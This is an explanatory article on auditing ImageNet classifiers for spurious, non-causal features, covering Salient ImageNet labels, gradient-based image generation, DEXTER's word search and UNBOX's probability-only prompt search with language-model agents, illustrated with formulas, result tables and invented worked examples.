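# Finding the non-causal features an image classifier relies on with high-scoring generated images, Grad-CAM maps and collected descriptors

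## Classifier scores and features that predict a label without causing it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from photographs labelled with their class, but the labels don't mark which part of the photograph shows it. A classifier may therefore recognise a snorkel partly, or even mainly, by the water around it. The water is then a spurious feature, or non-causal feature, because it accompanies snorkels in the training photographs but does not make anything a snorkel. Ordinary accuracy tests seldom expose this reliance on water, since the test photographs usually come from the same sources as the training photographs and also show snorkels near water.

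*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) looks for non-causal features by combining three kinds of evidence: generated images that the classifier scores highly for a chosen class, heatmaps of the regions that support the score, and lists of words whose images score well. How much this evidence can prove depends on what a score measures and on what "non-causal" means.

### From an image to a score

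Research on spurious features often uses ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 training images per class. Carnemolla and colleagues probed two classifiers for these classes, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network that passes small filters across the image and combines local patterns into larger ones. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and relates every square to every other. They generated the probe images with a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains.

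The last layer but one of ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 numbers, each the activation of one internal feature. The final layer adds these numbers up, with different weights for each class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the result for class k as

fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

where x is the image, φⱼ(x) the activation of feature j, wₖⱼ the weight of that feature for class k, and bₖ a constant. This sum is the logit of the class, and it can take any value, positive or negative. Suppose one internal feature responds to waves and has a positive weight for "snorkel". Waves then push the snorkel logit up whether or not the picture contains a snorkel.

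A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For an invented classifier with three classes:

| Class | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel | 4 | 54.6 | 0.844 |
| scuba diver | 2 | 7.4 | 0.114 |
| fountain | 1 | 2.7 | 0.042 |

If the snorkel logit rises from 4 to 6, the snorkel probability rises to 0.976. The same happens if the snorkel logit stays at 4 and the two other logits each fall by 2, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits. A higher probability may therefore reflect more evidence for the target class (the class whose score the auditor tries to raise) or less evidence for the other classes.

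Practitioners often call the probability the classifier's confidence, but that term overstates what the probability means. The probabilities always sum to one, and ImageNet-1K has no class for "none of these", so a picture of something outside its classes still gets a full set of probabilities, one of which may be very high.

An auditor's access to the classifier determines which of these numbers they can read. With black-box access, which is all that many commercial services offer, the auditor submits an image and sees only the output probabilities. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input or internal value changes slightly. Carnemolla and colleagues designed their search for black-box access, so their score is the probability after softmax.

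### Why training favours any cue that predicts the label

Standard training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. In the example above, raising the snorkel probability from 0.844 to 0.976 lowers the loss on a snorkel photograph from 0.17 to about 0.02. The loss does not depend on which part of the image raised the probability, so any cue that is more common in snorkel photographs than in others can lower it, whether that cue is the tube, the water or a photographer's watermark.

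*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) gives several ImageNet examples of how such cues get into photographs. Anglers often hold up a tench for the camera, so many tench photographs show human hands. Divers photograph white sharks from inside cages, so the cages appear in the pictures. Watermarks seem to be more common in Granny Smith images than in other classes. In each case, the classifier under study had learned to associate the cue with the class.

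A classifier can rely on a cue that appears in only a minority of the training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. That was enough for several classifiers to label pictures of a feeder without any bird as "hummingbird".

Small objects make the problem worse. *Corner Cases* (2025) estimates that the object fills about half the pixels of an average ImageNet photograph, but in *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) list snorkels among the objects that often appear beside much larger spurious features. When they covered or replaced the object in photographs from 15 such classes, a small transformer called DeiT still chose the original class more than half the time. The edited photographs look unlike anything in the training data, so the exact rate is somewhat uncertain, but DeiT plainly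 didn't need the object for many of these predictions.

Accuracy alone does not show how far a classifier depends on context. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, compared the networks EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, whose ordinary accuracy differed by 0.37 percentage points. Adding noise outside the object widened the gap to 9.23 points.

Larger and newer systems also rely on non-causal features. *SpurLens* (2025) tests five multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input, on 100 ImageNet classes. Of the cues that GPT-4 proposed for "high-speed train", an overpass had the largest measured effect in all five models.

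Using context is sometimes reasonable, however. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick, which the glare of its flame can hide completely. Although the flame is not part of the stick, it is good evidence that one is there. Relying on the flame becomes a problem when images contain flames but no matchsticks.

### Two senses of "causal"

A cue can be causal in the world or in the model. It is causal in the world if it makes the object a member of the class, as a breathing tube does for a snorkel and water does not. It is causal in the model if changing the cue alone changes the score, which means the classifier relies on it. A cue can be causal in either sense without being causal in the other, since a classifier might ignore the tube and respond to the water.

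An auditor looks for cues like the water, which does not make something a snorkel but still changes the snorkel score. A "non-causal feature" in this literature therefore causes the score but not the label. Carnemolla and colleagues use the term this way when they write of "non-causal features that the model treats as discriminative".

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) avoid the ambiguity by using the terms "core" and "spurious". They call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it. The first version of the paper was titled *Causal ImageNet* and used "causal attributes" for core features. The new term is clearer because the definition is about membership in the class, not about any model.

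Their appendix also offers a formal version. Let L be the label, C the core features and S the spurious features. Given C, the label and the spurious features are independent:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

Someone who already knows that a breathing tube is present learns nothing more about the label from the water. But a classifier receives only pixels, and when the tube is tiny, half hidden or outside the frame, the water does add information. A cue that is redundant by definition can therefore still lower the training loss. Singla and Feizi call the formal definition incomplete because other common causes may connect the variables in practice.

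Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. Singla and colleagues found one internal feature that seems to respond to mountains and contributes to six classes. It is core for mountains, valley and volcano, and spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski.

Neuhaus and colleagues define the terms slightly differently. They call a cue "correlated" if it merely accompanies a class, and "spurious" only if the classifier uses it. The cue is "harmful" if it is enough, without the object, to make the classifier predict the class. To demonstrate harm, they collected real photographs, such as feeders without hummingbirds, that four different classifiers all assigned to the class. Because they kept only these photographs, the collection shows that such errors exist but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

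### How Salient ImageNet obtained its labels

A person has to judge whether each feature is core to a class, and 2,048 internal features and 1,000 classes make about two million pairs. Singla and Feizi reduced this number in several steps. They began with a robust ResNet-50, a network whose training included images with small alterations designed to mislead it. Earlier work had found that the internal features of such networks often correspond to things a person can name.

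For each class, they took the training images that the robust network assigned to it and averaged each internal feature's activation over those images. They multiplied this average by the feature's weight for the class to get its mean contribution to the logit, then kept the five features with the largest contributions.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared two panels. One described the class in words and photographs. The other showed the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where the feature responded in each image, and copies of those images that the researchers had altered to increase the activation. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires.

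Five workers judged each pair of class and feature. They said whether the feature showed part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. A feature counted as spurious if the majority chose a separate object or the background, and otherwise as core. Of the 1,160 features in 232 classes, 160 were spurious. Singla and colleagues later extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes and obtained 4,370 core and 630 spurious labels. In 15 classes, including snorkel, all five features were spurious.

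The wording of the question affected how workers labelled features. In a pilot study, Singla and Feizi described a spurious feature as one that a person could remove without changing the label. Workers marked "limbs" as spurious for dogs, since a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. The researchers then switched to asking whether the feature belongs to the object, which makes limbs core. The published labels therefore treat a feature as core if it is part of the object, even if people can recognise the object without it.

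The workers also labelled the features of one robust network, so marking water as spurious doesn't show whether another classifier uses it. Singla and Feizi tested this separately by adding noise to the marked regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified images of drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. For this class, the labels and the noise test together are strong evidence that the ResNet-50 relies on spurious features.

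The workers saw only five features per class, so many cues never reached them. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ones, which suggests that there are more below the fifth. Neuhaus and colleagues examined the same robust network and noticed that its top five hummingbird features picked out very similar photographs, so the method missed the bird feeder. They also found graffiti on freight cars and foliage around koalas, neither of which has a spurious label in the dataset. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may also miss properties without a location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, because a heatmap cannot highlight them. A class without spurious labels may therefore still have spurious features. Similarly, the five spurious labels for snorkel show only that no feature for the tube ranked among the top five,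 and the network may still have one at a lower rank.

### Image, map and words

*UNBOX* uses three kinds of evidence to investigate what ResNet-50 relies on for the snorkel class: generated images, Grad-CAM maps and descriptors. An auditor generates an image to which ResNet-50 gives a high snorkel probability and checks whether it shows a tube. If it shows only waves and fish, something in the image was enough for a high score without the snorkel. A Grad-CAM map, a coarse heatmap computed from gradients, marks the regions whose internal features support the score, which helps narrow down whether the waves or the fish contributed. Descriptors are words that the auditor keeps because images generated from them score highly. A descriptor such as "waves" names a suspected cue that the auditor can try in other images. Carnemolla and colleagues report that water, waves or marine animals often trigger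 the snorkel class in ResNet-50 more than the snorkel itself does. The images and descriptors require only black-box access, but the map requires gradients and hence white-box access. None of the three changes the water while keeping everything else in the image fixed, so together they give good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on water, but confirming it still requires a direct test.

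## Generating high-scoring images by following the classifier's gradients

An auditor with white-box access can make an image that ResNet-50 scores highly for "snorkel" by starting from almost any image and changing it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. Researchers call this search activation maximization. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. For class k, the search looks for

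x* = argmaxₓ [ fₖ(x) − λR(x) ]

where fₖ(x) is the logit of the class, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The methods below differ mainly in how they keep the image natural.

### From pixels to a learned image generator

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this objective to an ImageNet classifier. Their penalty was the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours. They started from an image of zeros, followed the objective's gradient with respect to every pixel, and added the average training image at the end. The resulting images contained recognisable pieces of the class, such as dog faces and fox ears, but did not look like photographs.

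Simonyan and colleagues raised the logit, since the probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall. The gradient of the log-probability shows how much this can affect the search:

∇ log pₖ(x) = ∇fₖ(x) − Σⱼ pⱼ(x) ∇fⱼ(x)

For the invented three-class classifier from the previous section, which gave snorkel a probability of 0.844, the right-hand side is 0.156 times the gradient of the snorkel logit, minus 0.114 times the gradient of the scuba diver logit, minus 0.042 times the gradient of the fountain logit. If the gradients have similar sizes, each step removes evidence of divers almost as strongly as it adds evidence of snorkels. When the researchers maximized the probability, the class was harder to see in the images. The later diffusion-based methods still use the probability when the target is a class, so if a snorkel image has no divers, competition between the "snorkel"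 and "scuba diver" classes may be part of the reason.

A high score doesn't guarantee a recognisable object either. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) followed the gradients of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and reached probabilities of 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images. They also used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the output probabilities. It kept the best image for each class, altered copies at random, and replaced the best image whenever a copy scored higher. When it changed pixels independently, the median probability across classes was 21.6%, although the images for 45 classes passed 99%. When a small network generated the images as regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88.1%.

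Many of the patterns contained some feature typical of the class, though people usually notice it only once they know the class. The starfish image combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. The search only has to find something that distinguishes the class from the others, so even a strange image may contain a cue the classifier uses, including a spurious one such as blue water.

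Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that such images exist because a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The classifier divides all possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to "starfish" may be much larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside that region can score very highly without looking like a photograph. A model of p(x) could flag such an image as improbable, but in 2014 these models did not yet work well on data as varied as ImageNet.

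A learned image generator offers a practical substitute. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues placed one in front of the classifier. The generator G turns a list of numbers z into an image, and the search changes z instead of the pixels:

z* = argmax_z fₖ(G(z))

Because G has learned to produce realistic images, the search mostly stays among images a person can interpret. It also cannot find images that G cannot produce.

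### Searching over prompts and noise

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, used a text-to-image diffusion model as the generator and searched over its prompt. Such a model reads a prompt through a text encoder, here one called CLIP, which starts by turning each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. DiffExplainer lets one or more of these vectors take any value, whether or not it matches a real word. A vector of this kind is a soft prompt. The search looks for the soft prompt t that minimises the average loss over random starting noise z:

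t* = argminₜ E_z [ −log pₖ(G(z, t)) ]

At each optimization step, DiffExplainer generates an image from new noise, computes the classifier's probability for the target class, and uses the gradient to update the soft prompt. If the noise were the same every time, the soft prompt would fit that one sample and might not work for others. The gradient must pass back through every denoising step. Ordinary diffusion models may need hundreds of these steps, so Pennisi and colleagues used a faster version with fewer than ten.

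For CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the "dog sled" images showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. The "bee" images showed flowers, and the "flagpole" images showed the American flag. The 2016 generator had produced bees for "bee", and Pennisi and colleagues argue that the bias wasn't visible because that generator could only reproduce its training data. Their explanation is plausible, but they show only a few examples. The two results are also compatible, since CaffeNet may give high "bee" scores to both bees and flowers. The flower images suggest that a high score doesn't require a bee, but they don't show that a bee has no effect on the score.

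Pennisi and colleagues also tried to automate the human judgements behind Salient ImageNet. For each of a class's five main features, they searched for a prompt that raised both the feature's activation and the class probability. They generated ten images from the prompt and used a segmentation model to measure how much of each image the named object filled. If the average share was too small, they called the feature spurious. Across 90 classes, agreement with the human labels was high when a class's five features were all core or all spurious, and exceeded 80% for animate objects. Agreement fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture of core and spurious features.

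The researchers attribute the disagreement to the human labels, which depend on heatmaps of individual photographs. The objective may be another cause. Because it also raises the class probability, the generator may draw the object even when the feature responds to the background.

A prompt leaves many details of an image to chance, so Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein searched over more of the diffusion process in *DiG-IN*. They used a deterministic sampler, which means the image depends only on the starting noise, the text vectors and a "null text" that stands for an empty prompt. The diffusion model compares its predictions with and without the text to strengthen the text's influence. *DiG-IN* can change the starting noise, as well as a separate text vector and null text for each denoising step. An auditor can then minimise any loss that has a gradient.

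One such loss raises a class's probability in one classifier and lowers it in another, which produces images on which the two disagree. Augustin and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one that matches images to the text of the class names. The generated images suggested that the text-based classifier mistakes waffles for waffle irons and stone bridges for steel arch bridges. They then retrieved real photographs of the same subjects from the web collection LAION-5B and found the same errors. The classifier also labelled 14% of ImageNet's "viaduct" validation photographs as "steel arch bridge". These checks are stronger evidence than the generated images, because the diffusion model did not make the photographs.

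DiG-IN can also raise or lower the activation of a single internal feature. Augustin and colleagues examined four features in a large ImageNet network, all of which responded to some kind of water. Each feature's average activation was between 12.7 and 18.2 on images generated for it, but no more than 2.7 on images generated for any of the other three. The word "water" may therefore cover several distinct cues, only some of which contribute to a given class.

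In another experiment, they started from a real photograph of a fiddler crab and changed a feature that Salient ImageNet labels as spurious for that class. A penalty discouraged changes to the crab itself. Raising the feature made the sand more prominent and increased the class probability from 0.93 to 0.99. Lowering it removed the sand and reduced the probability to 0.04. This is one selected photograph, and the crab also changed slightly, but the comparison isolates the effect of the sand much better than a newly generated image could.

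### How DEXTER turns the search into words

Soft prompts and DiG-IN's text vectors do not have to correspond to words, so the auditor still has to look at the images to name the cue. Pennisi and colleagues tried forcing a single vector to match a real token and obtained "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee". Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) built a full method around this idea in *DEXTER*, and some of the same researchers later developed UNBOX.

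DEXTER starts from a sentence with six blanks: "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___". BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills them in. On its own, BERT would fill them with words that commonly fit such a sentence, so DEXTER places a soft prompt before the sentence to steer BERT's predictions. The soft prompt is a single vector of 768 numbers, which worked better than three, five or ten vectors in a trial on eight classes. The search changes only this vector, while BERT, CLIP, the diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed.

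For each blank, BERT assigns a logit to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. Taking the token with the highest logit would block the gradient, because a small change in the logits usually leaves the choice unchanged. DEXTER instead uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logits and selects the token with the highest result. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to be selected, but others can be too. The output is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the selected token and 0 for all others. When computing the gradient, Gumbel-softmax treats this choice as if it were a smooth softmax over the same noisy logits.

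The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, reads its prompts through CLIP, whose vocabulary of 49,408 tokens only partly overlaps with BERT's. A fixed matrix M translates between them:

o_CLIP = o_BERT M

Each row of M corresponds to one BERT token and has a single 1 in the column of the matching CLIP token. If a BERT token has no match, its row is all zeros and choosing it adds nothing meaningful to the prompt, so the search learns to avoid it. DEXTER can therefore fill blanks only with tokens found in both vocabularies, and must describe any other cue indirectly.

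Stable Diffusion then generates an image in four denoising steps, and the classifier scores it. The activation loss is −log pₖ for a class, as in ordinary training, and the negative of the feature's activation for an internal feature. The gradient of this loss can be backpropagated through the classifier, Stable Diffusion, CLIP, the matrix and BERT to the soft prompt, but Carnemolla and colleagues found that it was so small by then that the search slowed down or failed to converge.

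They added a second loss with a much shorter path. For each blank i, DEXTER stores a target word yᵢ, the most successful word so far, and trains the soft prompt to make BERT predict it. For a single target class and N blanks, the total loss is

L = −log pₖ − Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ log sᵢ(yᵢ)

where sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that BERT gives to the target word in blank i. The gradient of the second term passes only through BERT.

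A poor word could become the target because one of its images happened to have a low loss, so DEXTER records the activation losses for every word it has tried in each blank. A word replaces the current target only if its average loss is lower than the reference loss stored with that target. Suppose the target is "ocean", with a reference loss of 0.8, and BERT proposes "lake" for the third time. The first two images for "lake" had losses of 1.6 and 1.2, and the new one has a loss of 0.5. The new loss is below 0.8, but the average for "lake" is 1.1, so "ocean" remains the target.

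The history gives less protection when a word is new. If "lake" had first appeared with a loss of 0.5, its average would also have been 0.5, and it would have replaced "ocean" immediately. The published rule does not raise the reference loss again if later images of lakes score badly.

With a single target class, every word BERT fills into the sentence also receives the same loss from the image. If BERT fills the blanks with "diver", "sea" and "table" and the image scores well, "table" may become a target even though it contributed nothing to the score.

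The search takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 processors. Afterwards, other models can caption the images and write a report on possible biases.

### How well the optimised prompts work

Carnemolla and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on a robust ResNet-50. They used the 15 classes in Salient ImageNet with five spurious labels and 15 random classes with five core labels. For each prompt and class they generated 100 images and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. The table gives the average percentages.

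| Prompt | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes | All 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DiffExplainer caption | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over prompting with the class name comes from the spurious-feature classes. It gains 20 percentage points there and only 1.5 in the core-feature classes, where there was little room to improve. Plain prompts such as "A picture of a lion" already succeeded 100 times out of 100 for eight of the 15 core-feature classes.

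DiffExplainer's result is harder to interpret. The researchers tested captions derived from it and not its soft prompts, so the 39.8% may partly reflect what the captions lost. (The two halves in that row actually average 40.4, which points to a small error in the published figures.)

The scores also varied widely between classes. DEXTER's standard deviation was 31 points in the spurious-feature group and 15 in the core-feature group, with some classes scoring 100 out of 100 and others only about 20. If the two sets of 15 spurious-feature scores were independent, the 20-point advantage would have a standard error of about 13 points. A class-by-class comparison could be more precise, but the average alone is fairly weak evidence that DEXTER would beat the class name on other classes of this kind.

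The paper's appendix gives scores for eight classes, which allow part of that comparison. "Miniskirt" rose from 19% with the class name to about 97% with DEXTER's prompt, "ski" from 56% to 79%, and "library" from 76% to 96%. "Volleyball" fell from 66% to 55%. Each DEXTER score is an average of three batches of 100 images. The batches differed little, so random variation between images probably doesn't explain the large changes. But all three batches used the same final prompt, so they don't show whether a new search would find the same words.

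A low score for the class name is not by itself evidence of a spurious feature. The prompt "A picture of a magnetic compass" succeeded only 6% of the time, even though all five labelled features for that class are core. The generator may have drawn compasses unlike those in ImageNet, or drawn them badly.

The percentages also measure how well the search succeeded, not whether its words explain the classifier. DEXTER chose its prompts by their scores with this classifier and generator, so it should do well when the test images come from the same pair. Sometimes the best word is the class name. In one search for "patio", the target word moved from "head" and "book" through "tree", "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". That word worked as a prompt, but it doesn't show what the classifier uses in a picture of a patio.

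Carnemolla and colleagues then removed the auxiliary loss to see how much it contributed:

| Search | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes | All 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, no auxiliary loss | 11.1 | 36.3 | 23.7 |
| One word, with auxiliary loss | 34.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| Several words, no auxiliary loss | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Several words, with auxiliary loss | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

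The auxiliary loss added 20 points with one word and nearly 64 with several. Without it, the classifier's gradients led to prompts that did far worse than the class name. Much of DEXTER's success thus seems to depend on recording which words scored well, which requires only the classifier's output probabilities.

Even with the auxiliary loss, the one-word search did worse than the plain class name in the core-feature group (53.9% against 86.4%). Some of those names, such as "golf ball", don't fit into one blank, but "lion", "tiger" and "library" are single words, so the search evidently missed good words in some cases. A cue that never appears among DEXTER's words may therefore still raise the score.

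### What the restriction to natural images gains and hides

A diffusion model makes the results of activation maximization much easier to read. Carnemolla and colleagues scored image quality from 0 to 1 by comparing how close CLIP places an image to "Good photo." and "Bad photo." The 2016 generator averaged 0.74, DiffExplainer 0.89 and DEXTER 0.94. This measure doesn't use the classifier, so it shows only that the images look better, not that they explain the classifier better.

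Natural-looking images are also more relevant to ordinary use, because a classifier is more likely to be given a picture of a beach without a snorkel than the coloured patterns that fooled AlexNet. If a generated image of such a beach scores highly for "snorkel", real photographs might trigger the same mistake, and the auditor can look for some to test.

However, the restriction hides meaningless patterns that score highly. Examining a classifier with DEXTER doesn't stop it from giving 99.99% to meaningless noise, and someone could exploit that weakness deliberately. The generator may also be unable to draw a cue that occurs in photographs, or may draw it only rarely. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that DiG-IN can find a problematic case "as long as the diffusion model can generate it".

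Which features a search can reveal depends on what it can change. DiG-IN can alter an image's layout and fine detail through the starting noise, so it can reach cues that no short prompt describes. It may also produce subtle patterns that raise the score but that the auditor cannot recognise. DEXTER's six blanks make such patterns less likely but exclude anything that its words cannot make Stable Diffusion draw. For example, DEXTER could expose the watermarks that accompany Granny Smith apples in ImageNet only if BERT supplied a suitable word and Stable Diffusion drew a similar mark. Even if every generated image showed a clean green apple, the classifier might still rely on the watermark.

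## Searching for high-scoring prompts and words with output probabilities alone

UNBOX needs only the classifier's output probabilities and, unlike DEXTER, uses no gradients. After each generated image, one language model suggests how to change the prompt and another rewrites it. Carnemolla and colleagues drew on TextGrad, an earlier method in which a language model's written criticism takes the place of a gradient.

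The auditor doesn't need to know what the target class is. For example, they can pick output 801 of an ImageNet classifier without knowing that it stands for "snorkel". The search begins with the prompt "a picture of a random object", and neither language model receives the class name, so any information about the class in the final words must come from the probability of output 801.

### From a probability to the next prompt

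At step t, the diffusion model G turns the prompt pₜ into an image xₜ, and the classifier φ returns a probability for every class. The score sₜ is the probability of the target class j, after softmax:

xₜ = G(pₜ)

sₜ = φ(xₜ)ⱼ

A single probability doesn't indicate how to change a sentence, so UNBOX derives two quantities from it. The trend Tₜ compares the new score with a moving average of the earlier ones:

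s̄ₜ₋₁ = α sₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) s̄ₜ₋₂

Tₜ = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁

The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly old scores lose their influence. Carnemolla and colleagues do not give its value. They count the trend as "up" if Tₜ is above 0.0001, "down" if it is below −0.0001, and "flat" otherwise.

The intensity Iₜ measures how far the score falls short of a threshold, which is 0.01 in ordinary ImageNet runs:

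Iₜ = max{0, 0.01 − sₜ}

UNBOX sorts the intensity into "strong", "moderate" and "micro", which correspond to large, medium and small changes to the prompt. The intensity works a little like the step size in a gradient search.

A lookup table then turns the two categories into an instruction in plain English. If the score has risen but is still below 0.001, the instruction includes a note about the improvement and a request for strong variations in subject and context. If the score has risen and the intensity is "micro", the instruction is to make small adjustments in the same direction.

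The feedback agent, a language model, receives this instruction with the current prompt, the last ten pairs of prompt and suggestion, and the best prompts and words so far. It then suggests a change. Its standing instructions are to try another subject, setting or action if the score is very low, getting worse, or unchanged for at least three steps. The updater agent applies the suggestion and returns a new prompt of no more than 20 words. Both agents run on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI.

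Neither agent receives the image. If the prompt is "a swimmer" and the diffusion model adds a reef, the reef may raise the score, but the agents have only the word "swimmer" to work with.

### Three steps with invented numbers

This example uses invented prompts and scores. The target class is "snorkel", α is 0.5, and the opening prompt scored 0.0004, which is also the first average. Carnemolla and colleagues don't publish the boundary between "moderate" and "micro", so treating an intensity of zero as "micro" is an assumption.

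| Step | Prompt | Probability | Earlier average | Trend | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a glass bowl on a plain background | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0002 (down) | 0.0098 (strong) |
| 2 | a child splashing in a swimming pool | 0.0043 | 0.0003 | +0.0040 (up) | 0.0057 (moderate) |
| 3 | a swimmer above a coral reef with tropical fish | 0.0620 | 0.0023 | +0.0597 (up) | 0 (micro) |

In step 1, the score is below the average and far below 0.01. The agents are instructed to make a large change, and they replace the bowl with a child in a pool. The average becomes 0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0003.

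The pool raises the score to 0.0043, so the next instruction is more encouraging but still asks for a different subject or context. The agents keep the water and move the scene to a reef, and the average rises to 0.0023.

In step 3, the score passes 0.01 and the intensity falls to zero. From then on, the agents receive requests for small adjustments, although the classifier still gives 93.8% of the probability to other classes. The highest probability may well go to "coral reef", which is also an ImageNet class. The intensity would be the same at a probability of 0.99, so only the trend still rewards further improvement. No prompt has mentioned a breathing tube, and small adjustments to a reef scene may never introduce one.

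The signal is also crude at very low probabilities. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.00009 is ninefold, but UNBOX counts the trend as flat because the difference is less than 0.0001. DEXTER's loss uses the logarithm of the probability, so it would change clearly with the same rise. An UNBOX search that starts far from the target class must therefore rely largely on trial and error until a prompt scores a few ten-thousandths.

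At higher probabilities, the problem is random variation, because UNBOX generates one image per step and another image from the same prompt might score differently. If one prompt scores 0.30 and a nearly identical one scores 0.05, the trend may be "down" only because the diffusion model started from different noise. The moving average smooths the earlier scores but not the new one.

### How the search accumulates descriptors

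A search that keeps improving one prompt tends to settle on one cue. Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of the "dog sled" class, which may respond to huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothing. If snow raises the score first, the instructions then favour small changes to a snowy scene. Because the prompt is limited to 20 words, a later edit may drop the huskies to make room for more detail about the snow. The final prompt would then describe a snowfield, even if huskies had also raised the score earlier in the search.

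UNBOX therefore stores every prompt whose score reaches a second threshold, also 0.01 in ordinary runs. It splits the prompt into words and discards those with little meaning of their own, such as "the" and "with". The diffusion model then generates an image from each remaining word w alone, and the classifier scores it:

s(w) = φ(G(w))ⱼ

UNBOX keeps the five words with the highest scores so far. The feedback agent receives them at every step, so a word can influence later prompts even after it is dropped from the current one. The five words kept at the end of the search are the descriptors for the class.

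In the invented example, the prompt from step 3 passes the threshold and supplies five words. Suppose that, on their own, "swimmer" scores 0.008, "coral" 0.002, "reef" 0.031, "tropical" 0.0006 and "fish" 0.001. All five enter the list because it has five places, even though only "reef" scores above 0.01. If a later prompt supplies "mask", which scores 0.012 on its own, it replaces "tropical", the lowest-scoring word.

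A descriptor may have a very low score. A prompt can pass the 0.01 threshold while the other classes share 99% of the probability. With 1,000 classes, that threshold is only ten times the 0.001 each class would get if the classifier spread its probability evenly. The published procedure also applies the threshold only to whole prompts, so individual words only need to rank in the top five. An auditor should check each descriptor's probability before treating it as a cue.

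When Carnemolla and colleagues use UNBOX to look for weak groups, meaning subgroups of the data on which a classifier performs badly, they raise both thresholds to 0.9. The classifiers in those runs have only two classes. When a classifier favors neither, each gets a probability of 0.5, so almost any prompt would pass a threshold of 0.01.

An irrelevant word can also get on the list by chance, because each word's score comes from a single image. Suppose one in 50 images from an irrelevant word scores well. If the search tries 100 such words, the probability that at least one gets a high score is 87%. An auditor could reduce this risk by averaging over repeated trials, as DEXTER does. For example, the auditor could use 50 images for each of the final five words.

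Scoring words separately also loses cues that take more than one word to describe. "People in winter clothing" becomes "people", "winter" and "clothing", and the image for "clothing" might show shirts on a rail. The same can happen to class names. If "space bar" is split, a diffusion model is likely to draw "space" as stars and "bar" as a place that serves drinks. Eleven of the 30 ImageNet classes in UNBOX's main tests have two-word names.

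Even so, UNBOX's words are more closely connected to the classifier's output than words derived only from its internal features. In *TExplain*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to translate a classifier's internal features into input for a language model. They generated 1,000 sentences for each image and kept the most frequent words. For ImageNet's fish classes, "water" was even more prominent than "fish". This suggests that the features contain information about water, but the final layer might give it little weight. UNBOX scores each word using the classifier's output, so a high-scoring descriptor comes from an image that did receive a high target-class probability.

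### Time, queries and the stopping rule

UNBOX generates each image with FLUX.1-schnell, a fast diffusion model, in a single denoising step. A search step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, mainly because it also requires two replies from a large language model. A search can run for up to 1,000 steps, which would take a little over four hours, compared with about ten minutes for DEXTER on three H100s. If every search ran to the limit, 30 classes would take about five days and all 1,000 ImageNet classes about 174 days. Many searches may be shorter, but Carnemolla and colleagues don't report how many steps they typically took.

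Each full-length search also sends at least 1,000 images to the classifier, plus one for every word it scores. A commercial service may charge for these queries or limit their number. If the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, every score below 0.005 becomes zero, and the first two steps in the invented example would look the same. If it returns only the five most likely classes, the target class will be missing from most early results.

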